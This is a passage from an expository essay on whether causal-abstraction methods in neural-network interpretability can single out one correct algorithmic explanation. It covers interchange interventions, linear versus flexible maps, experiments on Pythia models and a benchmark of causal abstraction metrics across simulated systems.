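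The proof also requires every layer to preserve the whole input. If we remove the idle unit from our adding network, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations, although *b* + *c* is 5 for one and 4 for the other, so no map of that layer, however complicated, can make the rival account fit. But large networks may rarely lose information in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network used in current language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct before training begins, if we ignore rounding.

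Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since at least the 1980s. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program requires only some mapping from physical states to the program's states, then almost any object runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its maps meet causal requirements of this kind.

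### Networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues tested whether a computer can learn such maps in practice by comparing three kinds. One matches variables directly to units. Another allows linear changes of variables, limited to rotations and reflections. The most flexible uses a second, reversible neural network.

They first trained small networks on the task with two pairs of objects. Where the network appeared to store the comparisons depended on the choice of map. With linear maps, the accuracy of the three-step procedure for this task fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to indicate where the comparisons are stored. With the flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even for an untrained network with random weights.

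For one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the reversible network was too small, since the activations seem to contain the information the algorithm needs. Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that such maps are strikingly difficult to find, but the reversible network did well with the other two algorithms.

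The next task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses which name to output. The networks were Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet with flexible maps, the algorithm aligned with untrained models of every size at 100% accuracy. It also aligned with the two smaller models after training, though less accurately.

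These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task. They also show that the accuracy score misses some failures, because it counts only runs with swaps. Without a swap, an untrained model often gives the wrong answer, while the algorithm predicts the right one. So the account fails the simplest what-if question, which is what the model would answer if we gave it a different sentence. It can still score 100% because, in runs with swaps, the map can do the computation that the model can't.

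Sutter and colleagues also trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, where accuracy was low.

### Too few questions or a missing standard?

One conclusion is that we need some further virtue, such as simplicity, to choose among the accounts that pass the intervention tests. This would count against the derivative view. The other conclusion is that the tests covered too few what-if questions.

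The experiments mostly suggest that the tests included too few what-if questions. Accounts of untrained models fail when we also check runs without swaps, and a map that has merely memorized the old names fails on new ones. But adding inputs can't rule out the map that the theorem provides, because that map already covers every possible input. We would have to test other interventions, since the theorem covers only activations that we can produce by swapping between runs. If we raise one activation by 1%, the result will usually have no serial number, and we have no reason to expect the account to predict what happens next.

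The two accounts of the adding network are harder to separate, since their maps are simple and they agree about every possible setting of the activations. But changing the network itself can separate them. If we delete the idle unit, the network still adds correctly and the middle layer still contains *a* + *b*, but it no longer contains *b* + *c*. The natural account is therefore more stable. Interventionists can count this as a what-if answer, because a researcher can delete a unit, but the answer isn't about the outcome, which stays the same.

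### Restricting the map

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store information along directions in the space of activations. If the hypothesis is true, the restriction both excludes awkward maps and supports predictions about activations between or beyond those we have tested. If we adopt the restriction only for convenience, it is a standard separate from the tests.

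The hypothesis isn't true of every network. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a distance along that direction. They call such representations "patently non-linear". A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss the correct account of these networks. However, Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly.

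Linear maps don't guarantee a unique account either. The rival account of our adding network needed only addition and subtraction. If we allow only rotations, it no longer fits exactly. But if the idle unit stores 10*a* instead of *a*, we can rotate the activations so that one axis points along (1, 1, −0.1) and swap only the value on that axis. The network's answer will then be within 0.09 of the rival account's prediction for every pair of inputs, so after rounding the rival account scores 100% again. Whether the rival account passes therefore depends on the scale of a unit that has no effect on the answer.

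Another proposal is to prefer simple maps, or to count the map's length as part of the explanation. The map for the rival account takes a few lines, while the table of mixed codes has 999,000 entries. This difference in length is a good reason to reject the table, even though a shorter map doesn't answer any more what-if questions. We also have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which are small programs that learn to read information off a network's activations. A complex probe can memorize the right answers instead of finding information the network uses. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers proposed several remedies, including one based on description length, but never settled the matter.

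We can make the choice less arbitrary by comparing trained and untrained networks. In the largest Pythia model, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. That map's accuracy is therefore no evidence of what the model learned. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and was close to perfect by the end. Sutter and colleagues feel that this pattern favours linear representations, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. If we credit an account only for accuracy that the same kind of map can't achieve on an untrained model, we are asking a further what-if question, which is whether the account would have fitted as well if the model had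 learned nothing.

### Predicting what a network will do next

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map between them is complicated, and deny only that every implementation is deeply explanatory. They think such maps look "impeccable" by interventionist standards, because they provide perfect control over the network for every question the algorithm covers. They find it hard to imagine what more we could ask for if we wanted to explain one fixed set of responses by one machine at one time.

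But we usually want more than that. We see a small sample of what a system does and want to know how it will behave elsewhere. We may also want to predict what it will do after further training. And a task such as summarizing a text has no complete list of cases.

Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If our explanation is that she compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, we should expect her to succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, we were wrong about her method, or it works only for faces. A map with separate entries for shapes and faces gives us no expectation about arrows.

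Geiger and colleagues argue that such predictions work only if the variables we find are "native to how the system works", so that new inputs affect them in the right way. They cite research in which linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variations of a task. For example, if the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, a variation might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

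This argument mostly adds what-if answers, such as how the network would respond to arrows or lira, and what it would do after more training. A defender of the derivative view can agree that these answers make an account better. The theorem's map might cover the arrows too, if they were among the possible inputs. But we would need to know how the network processes them to build the map, so we couldn't use it to find out. Someone who already knew every response would have less need for an account that generalizes, but she would still need to know how training would change the network, which a map of its present activations doesn't show.

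Geiger and colleagues also give simplicity a role in prediction. People and neural networks both tend to learn in ways that compress what they have seen, so a network is more likely to have learned a short algorithm than a long one. On this argument, simplicity is evidence about what the network will do, and an account isn't better just for being short.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, 2025) takes a broader approach, judging explanations of networks by many virtues at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw these virtues from four philosophical traditions, which they call Bayesian, Kuhnian, Deutschian and nomological. The Deutschian tradition, named after the physicist David Deutsch, values explanations that are hard to vary while still fitting the facts. The theorem's maps lack this virtue, since we could fit the opposite prediction just by changing an entry. Other virtues,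 such as simplicity and unification, are closer to the economy view and the independent-value view. Because the framework combines these virtues, someone can use it without deciding which of them matter for their own sake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say researchers still need a clear definition of simplicity.

### Testing the measures

To test which measures distinguish good accounts from bad ones, we need systems whose correct high-level description people already agree on. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten such systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*.

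| System | Detailed description | High-level description |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Simulated particles | A gas law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations |
| Heat in one dimension | Randomly moving particles | The heat equation |
| Heat in two dimensions | A vibrating lattice | The heat equation |
| Magnet | A physical simulation | The Ising model of neighbouring units |
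| Small transformer | Internal activations | A program that ranks symbols |
| Gene network | Genes with several levels of activity | An on–off rule |
| Logic circuit | Single wires | Gates that handle several bits |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | On–off logic gates |
| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors | Logic gates, or the processor's instructions |

For each system, the study used a handwritten map between the two descriptions, along with faulty versions of the model or map. It then applied more than thirty measures. Some compare only what the two models do when left alone. Others compare how outputs respond to inputs, the information in the models' states, or the effects of interventions inside them. The test was whether the measures gave low error to the correct description and high error to the faulty ones. The study did not test whether they could be used to discover a description.

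Measures based on interventions did best. Méloux and colleagues also designed six subtle faults, which don't show up in ordinary observation or appear only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of them. The only measure to detect all six was the one they propose, the causal abstraction error. To calculate it, we

1. choose an intervention on one or more high-level variables,
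2. choose at random a detailed intervention that corresponds to it,
3. sometimes also disturb detailed variables that the high-level account leaves out, and
4. average the difference between what the high-level model predicts and what the detailed system does.

In another version, we choose the detailed intervention first. Without step 3, both versions missed two of the six faults. Steps 2 and 3 together test for conditional irrelevance. The measure therefore improves on rival measures by covering more what-if questions, and it doesn't reward abstraction or simplicity.

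For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a faulty account reliably. Rare errors took more interventions to detect. In one experiment, the faulty account of a ranking program was wrong only when the first symbol in a sequence was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the sequence. If an account is wrong in 1% of cases, we need about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of catching the error.

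The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, since the same researchers designed both it and the faults. Measures that rely on observation were bound to miss faults that observation can't reveal. Some of these measures penalize complexity in the high-level model but not in the map, so the benchmark didn't test simplicity as a way to choose among maps.

More importantly, the benchmark compares correct accounts with broken ones, but we need to choose among accounts that all pass. The processor has two correct high-level descriptions, one in terms of logic gates and one in terms of instructions. A perfect measure of error would give both a score of zero, so we couldn't use it to tell which one better explains why a program crashed. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't rule out gerrymandered maps or identify which valid accounts are good explanations.

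They do require a constructive abstraction. This excludes the rival account of our adding network, because *T* depends on all three units. If we swap all three between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7), the network answers 16 instead of 13. But as with *Red* and *U*, if we had started with *T*, *u*₂ and *u*₃, we would have had to exclude *a* + *b* instead.

### How far the comparison with the pigeon goes

Franklin-Hall objected that interventionism recommends good explanations only if someone has already chosen suitable variables. The theorem seems to confirm this for networks, since we can make any algorithm fit if we can choose the variables freely. In both cases, people have suggested restricting the choice to natural variables. Geiger and colleagues note that this restriction would have to rest on something other than a purely interventionist account of explanation.

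But the pigeon's lumped variable has a different fault from the theorem's maps. Blanchard could object that it leaves open what would happen if the target were green and nothing else changed. The theorem's maps answer every what-if question about the swaps they cover, because we filled in the answers in advance.

Researchers can also run experiments on a network that they can't run on a pigeon. They can copy it, delete a unit, restore the unit and continue training, or train a thousand more networks from different random weights and see whether the same variables appear. Suppose *a* + *b* appeared in nearly all of those networks, and *b* + *c* only in the few that kept an extra copy of *a*. We would then have a reason to prefer the natural account, and that reason wouldn't depend on which variables we had started with.
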